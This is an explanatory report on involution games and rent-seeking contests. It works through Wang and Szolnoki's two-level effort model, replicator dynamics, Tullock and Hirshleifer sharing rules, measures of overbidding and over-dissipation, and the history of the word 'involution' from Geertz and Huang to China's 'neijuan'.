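# Involution games: why competitors for a fixed prize put in too much effort

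## What an involution game is and how its waste is measured

An involution game is a competition in which several players spend effort to win shares of a prize whose size none of them can change. A player who spends more gets a larger share, the others get correspondingly less, and nobody gets the effort back. The usual example is a cinema where one viewer stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand to see at all, and soon the whole audience is standing to watch the same film. A father in the Chinese television drama *A Love for Dilemma*, quoted in Asia Society's *Involution*, uses a longer version to describe schools, in which some people then climb on their seats and a few fetch ladders.

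Everyone in the cinema audience knows they would all be more comfortable sitting down, yet they stay standing. One explanation is that the cinema is a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice is bad for the group. Economists have long studied much the same problem as contests, in which rational rivals routinely waste part of the prize. Evolutionary theorists add that a strategy can spread by beating rivals even when it leaves its user worse off. Laboratory experiments suggest that people also enjoy winning for its own sake, or misjudge what they are doing.

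### Players, prize and sharing rule

Wang and Szolnoki (2022), in *Involution game with spatio-temporal heterogeneity of social resources*, set the game up with two levels of effort. Low effort costs c and high effort costs a larger amount, d. The members of a group then divide a fixed resource, M, in proportion to the effort each has made, and everyone pays for their own effort whatever they receive. (Contest theorists write V for the prize.)

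Suppose five people divide a prize worth 20 in proportion to their effort, which costs each of them either 1 or 3. If all five choose 1, each gets 4 and keeps 3 after subtracting the cost. If one of them goes up to 3, that player supplies three of the seven units of effort, gets about 8.6 and keeps about 5.6. The other four now keep about 1.9 each, though their effort hasn't changed. If all five go up to 3, each again gets 4 but keeps only 1.

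This is why modellers label low effort as cooperation and high effort as defection. The labels refer only to how a choice affects the other players, so they may seem backwards to anyone who thinks of hard work as public-spirited. Wang and Szolnoki describe the extra effort as a way of "buying some privilege", which comes out of the neighbours' shares. They measure how widespread this is by the fraction of the population using high effort, f_D, which they call the involution level. They also use a multiplier, β, to let a unit of high effort count for more or less than a unit of low effort. In the example above, β is 1.

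Economists call the formula that turns efforts into shares a contest success function. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2012), in *Overdissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments*, point out that it can be read in two ways. A player who makes three sevenths of the total effort gets three sevenths of the prize in a share contest, or a three-in-seven chance of the whole prize in a lottery contest. Shops dividing a fixed number of customers are closer to a share contest, and applicants for a single job are closer to a lottery. The two are equivalent for a player who cares only about average winnings.

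### Where the game settles

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the five-player example, high effort by everyone is an equilibrium, because a player who alone drops back to an effort of 1 gets a payoff of about 0.5 instead of 1. Low effort by everyone is not, because a player who alone switches to high effort raises their payoff from 3 to 5.6. The theory needs this idea to work out what well-informed, self-interested players would do, and so how much of the effort in a real competition needs further explanation.

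Biologists supplied a different test, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Once everyone uses an ESS, it does at least as well as any rare alternative. This test matters here because people often copy whoever is doing best instead of working out their own best reply. In a small group, effort that lowers a competitor's own payoff can still put that competitor ahead if it lowers the rivals' payoffs more.

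Neither idea says how a population gets to its resting point, or which one it reaches if there are several. For that, modellers use replicator dynamics, an equation in which a strategy spreads at a rate set by how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With only two strategies it reduces to

df_D/dt = f_D (1 − f_D)(π_D − π_C),

where π_D and π_C are the average payoffs to high and low effort. High effort spreads while it pays better and retreats while it pays worse, and the change is slow when nearly everyone already does the same thing. Wang and Szolnoki use a variant in which players imitate one another with a probability that rises with the gap in payoffs. Depending on the costs and the size of the prize, their population can end with everyone at low effort, everyone at high effort, or a lasting mixture.

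### Three measures of excess

Effort can be excessive by three standards. *Over-investment* is effort above the level that maximizes the competitors' total payoff. *Overbidding* is effort above the Nash equilibrium level. *Over-dissipation* is total effort that exceeds the value of the prize. The dissipation rate is total effort divided by the value of the prize, so over-dissipation means a rate above 1.

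Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, reports that Millner and Pratt, in 1989, put participants into pairs to compete for $8, with each person's chance of winning equal to their share of the pair's spending. A pair's combined profit would have been highest if both had spent nothing and let chance decide the winner. In equilibrium, each player spends $2. Against a rival who spends $2, spending $2 yields an average profit of $2.00, while spending $1 yields about $1.67 and spending $3 yields $1.80. The participants spent $2.24 on average.

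| | Effort each | Total effort | Dissipation rate | Average profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the pair | $0 | $0 | 0 | $4.00 |
| Nash equilibrium | $2.00 | $4.00 | 0.50 | $2.00 |
| Observed | $2.24 | $4.48 | 0.56 | $1.76 |
| Break-even point | $4.00 | $8.00 | 1.00 | $0 |

So the participants over-invested by the full $2.24 each, overbid by 24 cents, or 12%, and did not over-dissipate at all. Most of the loss in this experiment came from the equilibrium, which uses up half the prize before anybody makes a mistake or gets carried away. The five-player game is a starker case. When everyone chooses high effort the group spends 15 where 5 would have done, an over-investment of 10, yet there is no overbidding because high effort is the equilibrium, and the dissipation rate is only 0.75. (The best level there is 1 each and not zero, simply because the game offers nothing lower.)

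The more players a contest has, the less overbidding it takes to reach over-dissipation, where their total spending exceeds the value of the prize. In a lottery contest among n identical players, the equilibrium dissipation rate is (n − 1)/n, so over-dissipation requires overbidding by more than 1/(n − 1), which is 100% for two players, 33% for four and 12.5% for nine. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found a median overbidding rate of 72% across 30 experiments. At that rate, four players lose money on average, but two players spend 86% of the prize and still share a profit.

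The literature does not distinguish between the terms. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries use "overdissipation" only for total spending above the prize. They show that it cannot happen on average in equilibrium, because a player who expected to lose money could spend nothing instead. It can still happen in individual contests when players randomise. They calculate that when the highest effort always wins, it happens between 44% and 50% of the time, depending on the number of players.

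Experimenters tend to call any effort above equilibrium "over-dissipation". Sheremeta uses the word as a synonym for overbidding, and so describes the $8 experiment as showing over-dissipation of about 12%, although 44% of the prize's value was left over. Chowdhury and his co-authors also measured "overdissipation" from the Nash prediction, though their study later took the more accurate title *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) still calculates over-dissipation as average effort minus equilibrium effort. By contrast, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2024), call effort above equilibrium "overspending" and use "over-dissipation" only for a total above the prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) likewise draws the line where the ratio of costs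 to prizes equals one. In this field, "72% over-dissipation" therefore probably means effort 72% above equilibrium, not spending of 172% of the prize.

All three measures assume that effort produces nothing of value. This fits lobbying or standing up in a cinema, but it fits a patent race less well because, as Sheremeta notes, outsiders may benefit from the extra research.

### Two games it resembles

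The cinema example resembles the tragedy of the commons, in which herders or fishing crews each take a little more from a shared stock until they ruin it. Li, Ge and Shi (2026), in *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources*, distinguish the two by what happens to the resource. Players in a commons decide how much to take, which shrinks the stock, whereas players in an involution game decide how much effort to put into competing for a stock that stays the same size. The only damage in an involution game is therefore the effort the players use up.

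One industry can have either problem. If boats catch fish faster than the fish breed, the fishery has a commons problem. Suppose a regulator then protects the stock by capping the season's total catch, and the crews respond by buying bigger engines to get to the fish first. The crews are now in an involution game, and the engines are the waste. The cap does not reduce this waste, so it helps to know which problem an industry has.

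In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and then split equally among everyone, whether or not they contributed. Effort creates what the players share, but they put in too little of it. Defecting there means holding back, whereas in an involution game effort creates nothing and defecting means putting in more. Li and colleagues still group both games with the prisoner's dilemma, because in each of them what benefits the individual hurts the group. This similarity has let modellers use methods from cooperation research almost unchanged. The practical advice transfers less easily, since anything that encourages people to contribute more would make an involution game worse.

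### How the word changed its meaning

The anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser used "involution" in a 1936 essay to describe cultural forms that grow more intricate without turning into anything new. The term did not yet imply competition. Clifford Geertz, also an anthropologist, applied it to wet-rice farming in Java in his 1963 book *Agricultural Involution*. Huang's *Agricultural Involution and Bureaucratic Involution* summarises Geertz's comparison of Java and Japan from 1870 to 1940. Java's farming population grew by about 30 million, and the extra people worked in the paddies without a matching rise in the harvest. In Japan the number of farmers hardly changed, while fertiliser, better seed and machinery tripled output per worker. According to Asia Society, the additional Javanese labourers ate the additional rice, and the economy stagnated.

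Philip Huang, a historian of China, found a more extreme form of this in the Yangzi delta. In Songjiang prefecture, farmland per head fell from 3.9 mu in 1393 to 1.6 mu in 1816 (a mu is about a sixth of an acre). Families responded by moving from rice into cotton and silk. By Huang's figures, a mu of rice took 10 days of work, while a mu of cotton took 180, including spinning and weaving. The cloth was worth only three or four times as much as the rice, so a day's work on cotton brought in about a fifth as much as a day's work on rice. Families could accept this because women, children and old people did much of the work and had few other ways to earn. Huang (2025) says in *Why Is Involution (Not Evolution or Revolution) the Central Concept* that he translated "involution" into Chinese as *neijuan*, literally "rolling up inward".

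Around 2020 the word *neijuan* spread beyond academia. Students, parents, programmers and delivery riders in China began to use it to describe their own lives, and a photograph of a Tsinghua University student working on a laptop while riding a bicycle became its emblem. In a November 2020 interview in Sixth Tone, *How One Obscure Word Captures Urban China’s Unhappiness*, the anthropologist Xiang Biao contrasted the word's two senses. The old one described a farming society that repeated itself, lacked competition and did not progress. The new one describes an "endless cycle of self-flagellation" in which everyone pursues the same few goals and nobody feels free to stop. Huang attributes the word's success to schools and employers that set large numbers of people to compete for scarce places and judge them by scores, which he compares to an army crowding onto a single-log bridge. Officials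 have since adopted the word too. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that Li Qiang, China's top economic official, complained in 2024 of "spiraling involution" among companies, referring to price wars.

Both senses involve the feeling of working harder and getting nowhere, but the mechanisms differ. When a delta family took up spinning, its total output rose, though by less and less for each day of work. The family had too little land, and that would have been true even if the neighbours had worked less. A student who adds an hour of cramming may gain a good deal if the others do not, but if they all do it, the number of university places stays the same. The family faced diminishing returns, while the student is competing for a fixed reward, and only the student's case is an involution game. Modellers have not entirely dropped the older sense. Li and colleagues first define involution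 through "diminishing returns on individual efforts", then build a model in which the resource is fixed and extra effort brings no gain to the group as a whole.

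## The dilemma view: high effort pays whatever the others do

The simplest explanation is that the student crams because cramming leaves them better off whether or not the other students do it. Chaoqian Wang of George Mason University and various co-authors have built a series of models on this idea, treating involution as a social dilemma.

This view is attractive because it assumes so little. The players don't have to be anxious, spiteful or wrong about the odds. They can all understand the situation and agree that it is wasteful, and each will still have a good reason to keep putting in high effort. If the view is right, explaining the problem to them won't be enough to make them stop.

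### The payoffs

What a player receives depends on their competitive weight, which is c for low effort and βd for high effort. (Wang and his co-authors call this weight "utility", but it measures competitiveness and not well-being.) Write U for the total weight of everyone in the group, including the player's own. A low-effort player then keeps

cM/U − c,

and a high-effort player keeps

βdM/U − d.

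Suppose five players choose between an effort of 1 and an effort of 2, with β equal to 1 and a prize of 12.

| Players at high effort | Each low-effort player keeps | Each high-effort player keeps | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | – | 7 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 5 | – | 0.40 | 2 |

A low-effort player's gain from switching is the difference between their payoff and the high-effort payoff one row further down, because the switch adds one more player at high effort. The first player to switch goes from 1.40 to 2.00, and the last goes from 0.33 to 0.40. Switching also raises a player's payoff in every case in between, so all five end up at high effort with 0.40 each, when they could have had 1.40 each if they had all stayed at low effort.

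The player who switches first gains 0.60 but takes 0.40 from each of the other four, or 1.60 in all. The group therefore loses 1.00, which is the switcher's extra effort. Every later switch lowers the group's total by the same amount, so the last column falls by one each time. *Involution game with specialization strategy* (2023) defines involution by a falling ratio of profit to effort. The example fits that definition too, since the players earn 1.40 per unit of effort when they all hold back and 0.20 when none do.

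In this example, a player gains nine times as much from working hard when nobody else does as when everyone else does, even though players might say they work hard only because everyone else does. An informal promise to hold back is therefore fragile, because a player gains more from breaking it when more of the others keep it.

### How big the prize has to be

High effort doesn't pay at every prize. Let k be the number of a player's four rivals who already use high effort. The player keeps M/(k + 5) − 1 by choosing low effort and 2M/(k + 6) − 2 by choosing high effort. Subtracting one from the other, switching pays when

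M(k + 4) / ((k + 5)(k + 6)) > 1.

If no rival has switched, this requires a prize above 7.5. The required prize then rises with each rival who has switched, to 8.4, 9.3, 10.3 and finally 11.25. There are therefore three possible outcomes:

- Below 7.5, low effort is each player's best choice whatever the others do. It is also best for the group, so there is no dilemma.
- Between 7.5 and 11.25, switching pays if few rivals have done it and doesn't pay if most have. Low-effort and high-effort players coexist.
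- Above 11.25, high effort is each player's best choice whatever the others do.

Only the last case is a social dilemma in the strict sense, with the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. In the middle case, players still waste effort, but whether high effort is a player's best choice depends on what the others do.

With β equal to 1, the same calculation works for any group of n players. Low effort by everyone holds up as long as the prize is below

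n((n − 1)c + d)/(n − 1),

and high effort by everyone holds up once the prize is above

n((n − 1)d + c)/(n − 1).

In the report's opening example, where five players chose between efforts of 1 and 3, the two thresholds are 8.75 and 16.25. The prize was 20, well above the higher threshold, so high effort paid whatever the others did.

### From one group to a population

So far this is a calculation about a single group of players who know their own payoffs. Wang and K. Hui extended it to a whole population in *Replicator dynamics for involution in an infinite well-mixed population*, which appeared in Physics Letters A in 2021. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Memory-based involution dilemma on square lattices*, credit that paper with bringing involution into evolutionary game theory, together with *Modeling the social dilemma of involution on a square lattice*, which put the players on a grid. (This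 is Chaochao Huang, not the historian Philip Huang.)

"Well-mixed" means that the players have no fixed neighbours. Chance sorts them into groups of n, they play, and chance sorts them again. If a fraction f_D of the population uses high effort, the probability that a player meets exactly k high-effort rivals is

C(n − 1, k) f_D^k (1 − f_D)^(n − 1 − k),

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways of picking k rivals out of n − 1. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities gives the average payoff to each strategy, π_D for high effort and π_C for low effort.

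The replicator equation follows from these averages. The population earns f_D π_D + (1 − f_D) π_C on average, so high effort earns (1 − f_D)(π_D − π_C) more than average. Multiplying this difference by f_D, the fraction already using high effort, gives the rate at which that fraction grows.

The same result follows, apart from the speed, in the imitation model that Wang and Szolnoki use. The probability of copying somebody there is 1/(1 + exp(−gap/κ)), where the gap is how much better the other person is doing and κ measures how haphazard the copying is. Low-effort players meet high-effort players in proportion to f_D(1 − f_D). Some of them switch up, while some of the high-effort players they meet switch down. The difference between the two flows is

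df_D/dt = f_D (1 − f_D) tanh((π_D − π_C)/2κ).

Tanh always has the same sign as its input, so high effort spreads and declines under exactly the same conditions as before, and players don't need to work out a best reply.

When nearly everyone uses low effort, a newcomer at high effort almost always has n − 1 low-effort rivals. Low effort by everyone is then stable if

M(βd/((n − 1)c + βd) − 1/n) < d − c.

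When nearly everyone uses high effort, the same reasoning applies to a newcomer at low effort, and high effort by everyone is stable if

M(1/n − c/((n − 1)βd + c)) > d − c.

The five-player example again gives prizes of 7.5 and 11.25. Between them, neither all high effort nor all low effort is stable, so the population settles on a mixture of the two. Wang and Szolnoki note that this mixture is hard to solve for directly, and they infer that it exists from the instability of both extremes. A computer can easily find it for specific numbers. In the example, a quarter of the population uses high effort at a prize of about 8.3, half at 9.25 and three quarters at 10.2.

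The mixture is stable because a player gains less from switching to high effort as more rivals do so. This requires enough rivals. With two players and β equal to 1, the two thresholds coincide at a prize of 2(c + d), and as the prize rises past that value, high effort goes directly from never being the better choice to always being so.

Li and colleagues study competition with even fewer rivals. Their players move around a grid on which most sites are empty, and in the averaged version of the model each player faces a mean of 0.8 rivals. Low effort is 0.1 and high effort is 0.2. They conclude that everyone chooses low effort when the average resource is below about 0.585 and high effort when it is above 0.630, with a stable mixture possible in between. But their payoff formula implies that in this middle range universal low effort and universal high effort are both stable, and the population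 goes to whichever it starts closer to. At a resource level of 0.6, for example, high effort earns about 0.005 less than low effort if everyone else is at low effort, and about 0.003 more if everyone else is at high effort. A population could therefore be stuck at high effort even though the same prize would have supported low effort.

### Why a richer prize makes things worse

According to Wang and Szolnoki, the 2021 paper found that more abundant resources promote involution. This seems the wrong way round if one thinks of involution as a product of scarcity, but it follows directly from the payoffs. The gain from switching is

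M × (the extra share it wins) − (d − c).

The extra share depends on the players' efforts, not on the size of the prize, so doubling the prize doubles the benefit of high effort and leaves the extra effort required unchanged. In the five-player example, a player who switches alone to high effort goes from a fifth of the prize to a third. This gain is worth 0.8 when the prize is 6, which is less than the extra effort of 1, but 1.6 when the prize is 12.

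The argument holds for any sharing rule that depends only on the efforts, even if shares aren't proportional to effort. Huang and Wang use an exponential rule, in which each player's weight is e raised to a multiple of their effort, and high effort still spreads in their simulations as the prize grows. The argument also assumes that the cost of effort doesn't change with the prize. If the people competing for a larger prize also had better things to do with their time, d − c would rise along with M and the effect could disappear.

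But the waste stops growing once everyone in the five-player example has switched to high effort. The group then spends 5(d − c), or 5, more than it needs to, no matter how large the prize M is. As a fraction of the prize, this excess is 5/M, which shrinks as the prize grows.

| Prize | Population at high effort | Extra effort per group | Extra effort as a share of the prize | Average payoff per player |
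|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 9.25 | 50% | 2.5 | 27% | 0.35 |
| 11.25 | 100% | 5 | 44% | 0.25 |
| 12.5 | 100% | 5 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 100% | 5 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 100% | 5 | 5% | 18.00 |

The proportion wasted peaks at 44%, just as the last low-effort players disappear. Up to that point, a larger prize leaves the players worse off. When the prize grows from 7.5 to 11.25, the group has 3.75 more to divide but puts in 5 more units of effort, and each player's payoff falls by half. Payoffs don't return to their earlier level until the prize reaches 12.5. After that, the players keep any further increase in full.

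So a richer prize draws more people into high effort, but beyond a certain point it no longer increases the proportion wasted or makes the players worse off. When the prize is 100, everyone puts in high effort, yet each player is far better off than anyone competing for a prize of 7.5.

### What happens when high effort becomes more intense

The other two quantities in the 2021 paper are β, which sets how effective high effort is, and d, which sets how much effort counts as high. High effort appears at smaller prizes when β is larger. With d still at 2, it starts to appear at a prize of 5.7 if β is 1.2, at 7.5 if β is 1, and at 11.7 if β is 0.8. If β is 0.5, it never appears, because an effort of 2 then carries the same weight as an effort of 1 but subtracts twice as much from the payoff.

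The effect of d is less obvious, because d is both what a high-effort player puts in and the source of their competitive weight. Wang and Szolnoki report that when β is above 1, high effort becomes steadily less common as d rises. This is because a player can never win more than the whole prize, but there is no limit to what they can put in. High effort also declines as d rises when β is exactly 1. In the five-player example with a prize of 12, everyone chooses high effort if d is below about 2.15, some do if d is between 2.15 and 5.6, and nobody does if it is higher.

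When β is below 1 and the prize is large enough, raising d first increases high effort and then reduces it. Wang and Szolnoki found this in their simulations and say that the 2021 paper found much the same in a well-mixed population. The five-player formulas show why, for example when β is 0.8 and the prize is 20.

| High-effort cost d | Competitive weight βd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.96 | Everyone at low effort |
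| 2 | 1.6 | Everyone at high effort |
| 6 | 4.8 | About 36% at high effort |
| 12 | 9.6 | Everyone at low effort |

When high effort costs d = 1.2, a high-effort player bears a higher cost than a low-effort player but carries less weight, and so wins a smaller share of the prize. High effort wins a larger share only once d exceeds c/β, which is 1.25 here, and the larger share covers the extra cost only once d reaches about 1.42. At d = 12, a player who switches alone to high effort wins 71% of the prize instead of 20%, but the gain is worth 10 and the extra cost is 11.

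The first half of this pattern comes from the way β enters the model. The multiplier applies to all of a high-effort player's effort, so somebody who moves from 1 to 1.2 loses a fifth of the value of even their first unit. It seems more natural to assume that the first unit keeps its full value and only the additional effort is less effective, as when a tired employee gets less done in the evening than in the morning. If β applies only to the additional effort, the weight becomes c + β(d − c), and the initial rise disappears because raising d can then only discourage high effort. Wang and Szolnoki describe the case of β below 1 as "mostly just a theoretical option", since players in it have little reason to make the extra effort.

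A rise followed by a fall can have other causes, though. Under Huang and Wang's exponential rule, a small amount of extra effort may win too little to be worthwhile, while a large amount wins disproportionately more. In some of their simulations, high effort becomes more common and then less common as d increases. The general condition seems to be that a small increase in effort isn't worthwhile but a larger one is. Some real competitions may well be like this, since an applicant who studies a bit more but still misses the pass mark gains nothing.

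The table also shows a problem with using f_D to measure involution. When d is 2, everyone chooses high effort, and each group of five spends 5 more than it needs to. When d is 6, only 36% choose high effort, but each of them spends so much more that the group's extra effort is about 9. So f_D falls by nearly two thirds while the waste almost doubles. Huang and Wang justify the measure by saying that a higher f_D goes with more effort and a lower total payoff. That is true when d is fixed, but it can be false when d changes.

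A higher d means that people who work hard are working harder, which wins them more of the prize. This differs from a tax on effort, which makes high effort more expensive without making it more effective, and so always reduces the gain from switching to it.

### The limit that two effort levels impose

The model's main weakness is that players can choose between only two amounts of effort. Once they have all chosen the larger one, they can't compete any harder, however large the prize. This is the only reason the proportion wasted falls to 5% when the prize reaches 100. Li and colleagues list the two effort levels as a limitation and suggest letting players adjust their effort gradually.

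The choice of effort levels can double the over-investment even when the players and the prize stay the same. With a prize of 20 and efforts of 1 or 2, five players all choose 2, and their over-investment is 25% of the prize. With efforts of 1 or 3, they all choose 3, and it rises to 50%. If players who had settled at 2 could go up to 3, the first to do so would raise their payoff from 2 to about 2.45, and the rest would have reason to follow.

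The gap between the effort levels can also make the players look more restrained than they are. At a prize of 7, everyone in the original example stays at an effort of 1 because going up to 2 would leave a player worse off, although going up to 1.1 would help slightly. If players could take small steps, they would start to raise their effort as soon as the prize passed 6.25. Between 6.25 and 7.5, the players in the example hold back only because the next level is too far away.

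The two-level game is therefore much better for showing the direction of the incentives than for estimating how much effort is wasted. When five identical players can choose any level of effort and share the prize in proportion to it, their total effort in equilibrium equals 80% of the prize, whether the prize is 20 or 100.

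## The contest view: rational players waste part of the prize

Players who can choose any level of effort stop when one more unit would use up more value than it wins. Economists have been calculating that point since 1980, when Gordon Tullock published a model of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege such as a monopoly licence, a subsidy or a ban on imports. In these models, heavy effort is an ordinary equilibrium, and its size depends on the prize, the number of rivals and how effort determines each player's share.

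Suppose two players divide a prize of 100 in proportion to their effort. If one puts in E, the other's most profitable effort is √(100E) − E. This is 9 when the rival puts in 1, 25 when the rival puts in 25, 21 when the rival puts in 49, and zero when the rival puts in 100. So more effort is no longer always the better choice. A player does best by putting in more as the rival's effort rises to 25, and less as it rises further.

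A player never gains by raising effort above 25. If a player's effort is e and the rival's is E, the next unit of effort wins 100E/(e + E)². This is largest when E equals e, where it is 25/e, which is less than the unit spent once e exceeds 25. The same limit holds for any number of rivals if E is their combined effort. Even so, two players settle at 25 each and keep 25 each, when they could have kept 50 each by not competing.

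### How sharply shares respond to effort

Tullock's general sharing rule gives player i the share

e_i^r / (e_1^r + e_2^r + … + e_n^r),

where r sets how strongly shares respond to differences in effort. Suppose one of two players puts in twice as much as the other. That player gets 59% of the prize if r is 0.5, 67% if r is 1, 80% if r is 2 and 97% if r is 5. At r = 0 effort makes no difference, and as r grows without limit the highest effort takes everything. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, call r the elasticity of effort, because 1% more effort raises a player's competitive weight by r%.

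A low r suits competitions in which luck or personal taste matters a lot, and a high r suits those in which judges can measure small differences and act on them. Bitcoin mining is an unusually clear example of r = 1, because miners race to solve a computational puzzle for a set reward, and a miner's chance of being first equals its share of the computing power.

Economists have a reason for using this formula besides convenience. He and colleagues cite proofs that it is the only one to meet three conditions:

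- A player's share rises with their own effort and falls with anyone else's.
- How two players compare doesn't depend on a third.
- Multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the shares unchanged.

He and his colleagues call these "basic and widely accepted principles", but the last is open to dispute because it implies that efforts of 1 and 2 divide the prize the same way as efforts of 100 and 200.

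### How much effort the equilibrium requires

In equilibrium, a small increase in effort must cost as much as it wins. Let V be the prize and suppose that all n players are putting in e, so each has a share of 1/n. If one of them raises their effort by 1%, the extra cost is 1% of e. Their weight rises by r%, but the total weight rises too, so their share grows by only r(1 − 1/n)%. The gain is that percentage of V/n. Setting cost equal to gain yields

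e = r(n − 1)V/n².

Total effort is n times this, so the dissipation rate is r(n − 1)/n. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| Players | Effort each | Total effort | Payoff each | Payoff each if nobody competed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.00 | 50 | 25.00 | 50 |
| 5 | 16.00 | 80 | 4.00 | 20 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 95 | 0.25 | 5 |

As the number of rivals grows, each player puts in less effort, but total effort rises and the contest wastes more of the prize. Each extra unit of effort lowers the chance of winning that every existing unit provides. With one rival, half of those existing units are the player's own, which discourages the player from adding more. With 19 rivals, only a twentieth are, so players keep adding effort until the total is much closer to the value of the prize, although each supplies a small part of it.

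Halving the sharpness r halves everyone's effort, so five players waste 40% of the prize at r = 0.5 instead of 80% at r = 1. Inequality between players also reduces waste. If each unit of one player's effort counts half as much as the other's in a two-player contest, the formula that He and colleagues use for unequal players implies that each puts in about 22 instead of 25. The weaker player has less to gain from trying, and the stronger one can win with less effort.

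Players can reach the equilibrium without solving any equations. He and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, for r up to 1, players who keep moving towards their best reply end up there. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) notes that this equilibrium is the only one when payoffs are concave, meaning that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. So the players cannot escape the waste by finding a better equilibrium.

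Coordinating doesn't prevent this waste either. Suppose a mediator draws everyone's effort from a joint lottery, and each player decides before the draw whether to accept the result. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves that, in the contests it covers, no such scheme can reduce effort if the equilibrium is strict, meaning that any player who departs from it alone does worse. A player would always prefer to opt out. This assumes a single contest and no power to punish whoever opts out.

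### Why equilibrium waste stays within the prize

In a pure equilibrium, where each player chooses one definite level of effort, total effort can't exceed the prize, because players can avoid a loss by putting in nothing. This holds for any sharing rule, as long as players are free to put in nothing and don't value a unit of the prize more than a unit of effort.

The effort formula applies only up to r = n/(n − 1). Above that, it gives a dissipation rate above 1, and the players would rather stay out. The limit is 2 for two players, 1.25 for five and about 1.05 for twenty. With two players, r = 3 and a prize of 100, the formula gives an effort of 75 each. Each player would win 50 on average, for an average net loss of 25, so 75 can't be an equilibrium.

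Tullock accepted such numbers as correct. In his account, which Baye and colleagues quote, he says "I astonished myself" by finding that careful calculation leads people to overspend, and that a leading journal rejected the paper because the result could not possibly be true. When business students played the game at r = 3 in experiments and did not overspend on average, he concluded that "these people do not understand the game". *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, by Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, replaced the predicted spending of 150% of the prize at r = 3 with a figure between 97.5% and 100%, so the students' spending was closer to the theory than Tullock's prediction was.

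With more than two players, some can stay out while others compete. With 20 identical players and r = 1.5, the formula would give a dissipation rate of 142.5%. But there is an equilibrium in which three players each put in a third of the prize and the other 17 put in nothing. The three break even, and anyone who joined them would lose money. When players also differ in ability, working out who stays in can be very hard. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if enough players have an r between 1 and 2, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves the problem quickly in every large case. That makes it less plausible that real competitors have found such an equilibrium by calculation.

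Equilibrium theory explains why sensible people might use up 50%, 80% or all of a prize. It doesn't explain why average spending exceeds the prize in some laboratory contests. Imitating whoever is ahead can also push effort above the Nash level.

### When gaps in effort matter instead of ratios

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that under Tullock's rule a side that puts in nothing gets nothing, however little the other side spends. Both sides can therefore never stay at zero, because the smallest effort by one of them would take the whole prize. Yet countries do live in peace, and a country that surrenders usually keeps something, since a victor finds it costly to locate and carry off everything of value. Hirshleifer proposed making shares depend on the gap between efforts:

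share of player i = exp(k e_i) / (exp(k e_1) + … + exp(k e_n)),

where a larger k makes a given gap count for more. Under the ratio rule with r = 1, a player who leads by 20 to 10 gets 67% of the prize, but one who leads by 120 to 110 gets only 52%. Under the exponential rule with k = 0.04, both get 60%. Adding the same amount to everybody's effort changes nothing, whereas under Tullock's rule it is multiplying that changes nothing.

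This small change removes the equilibrium that the contest view relies on. Under the exponential rule, the next unit of effort wins a player with share p an amount kVp(1 − p). When all efforts are equal, p is 1/n, and the gain is

kV(n − 1)/n².

The level of effort doesn't appear in this expression. If effort has a constant cost of 1 per unit, every player wants to cut back when the gain is below 1 and do more when it is above 1, whether they are all at 10 or all at 50. If the gain is exactly 1 and there are two players, the marginal gain is highest when efforts are equal, so a player who cuts back saves more than they lose. With three or more, a player gains by moving in either direction. Identical players therefore have no equilibrium in which they all choose the same positive effort.

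If the prize is small enough, every player puts in zero effort. With k = 0.04, two players both stay at zero for prizes of up to 100, and each gets half the prize. For five players, the limit is about 111. For prizes between 111 and 156, a small increase in effort from zero still lowers a player's payoff, but a large one raises it. At a prize of 130, for example, a player who goes from zero to about 61 raises their payoff from 26 to 35.

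With larger prizes, the players' best replies form a cycle. With two players and a prize of 200, the best reply to zero effort is about 44, the best reply to 44 is 88, and the best reply to 88 is 132. The best reply to 132 is to give up and return to zero, which restarts the cycle. The only equilibrium is for both players to randomise their effort.

Large differences between the players can restore a definite outcome. In Hirshleifer's example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side puts in about 66 and gets 93% of the prize, while the other puts in nothing and still gains 6.7. Ewerhart and Sun (2024), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that with more players, at most one is active unless effort is very decisive, in which case some players randomise. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) shows that even identical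 players can then split into those who sometimes spend nearly the full value of the prize and those who never compete.

The failure depends on both the exponential form and the constant cost per unit of effort. If an effort of e costs e²/50 instead of e, the two players competing for 200 settle at 50 each, because each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) also found ordinary equilibria with positive effort for two other difference-based rules, which Skaperdas and Vaidya had derived in earlier work on contests to persuade an audience. Rising costs seem realistic for students and employees, whose tenth hour of work in a day is harder than their second, but seem less realistic for a company that buys advertising at a fixed price.

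Papers on involution use both kinds of rule. Wang and Szolnoki make shares depend on ratios, as do Li and colleagues. Huang and Wang use the exponential rule and call 1/k a "social temperature"; the prize is divided more evenly as it rises. Li (2023), in *Involution game with strategy of specialization*, also uses the exponential rule, and reports that Wang and his co-authors started with it before changing it in their work on uneven resources.

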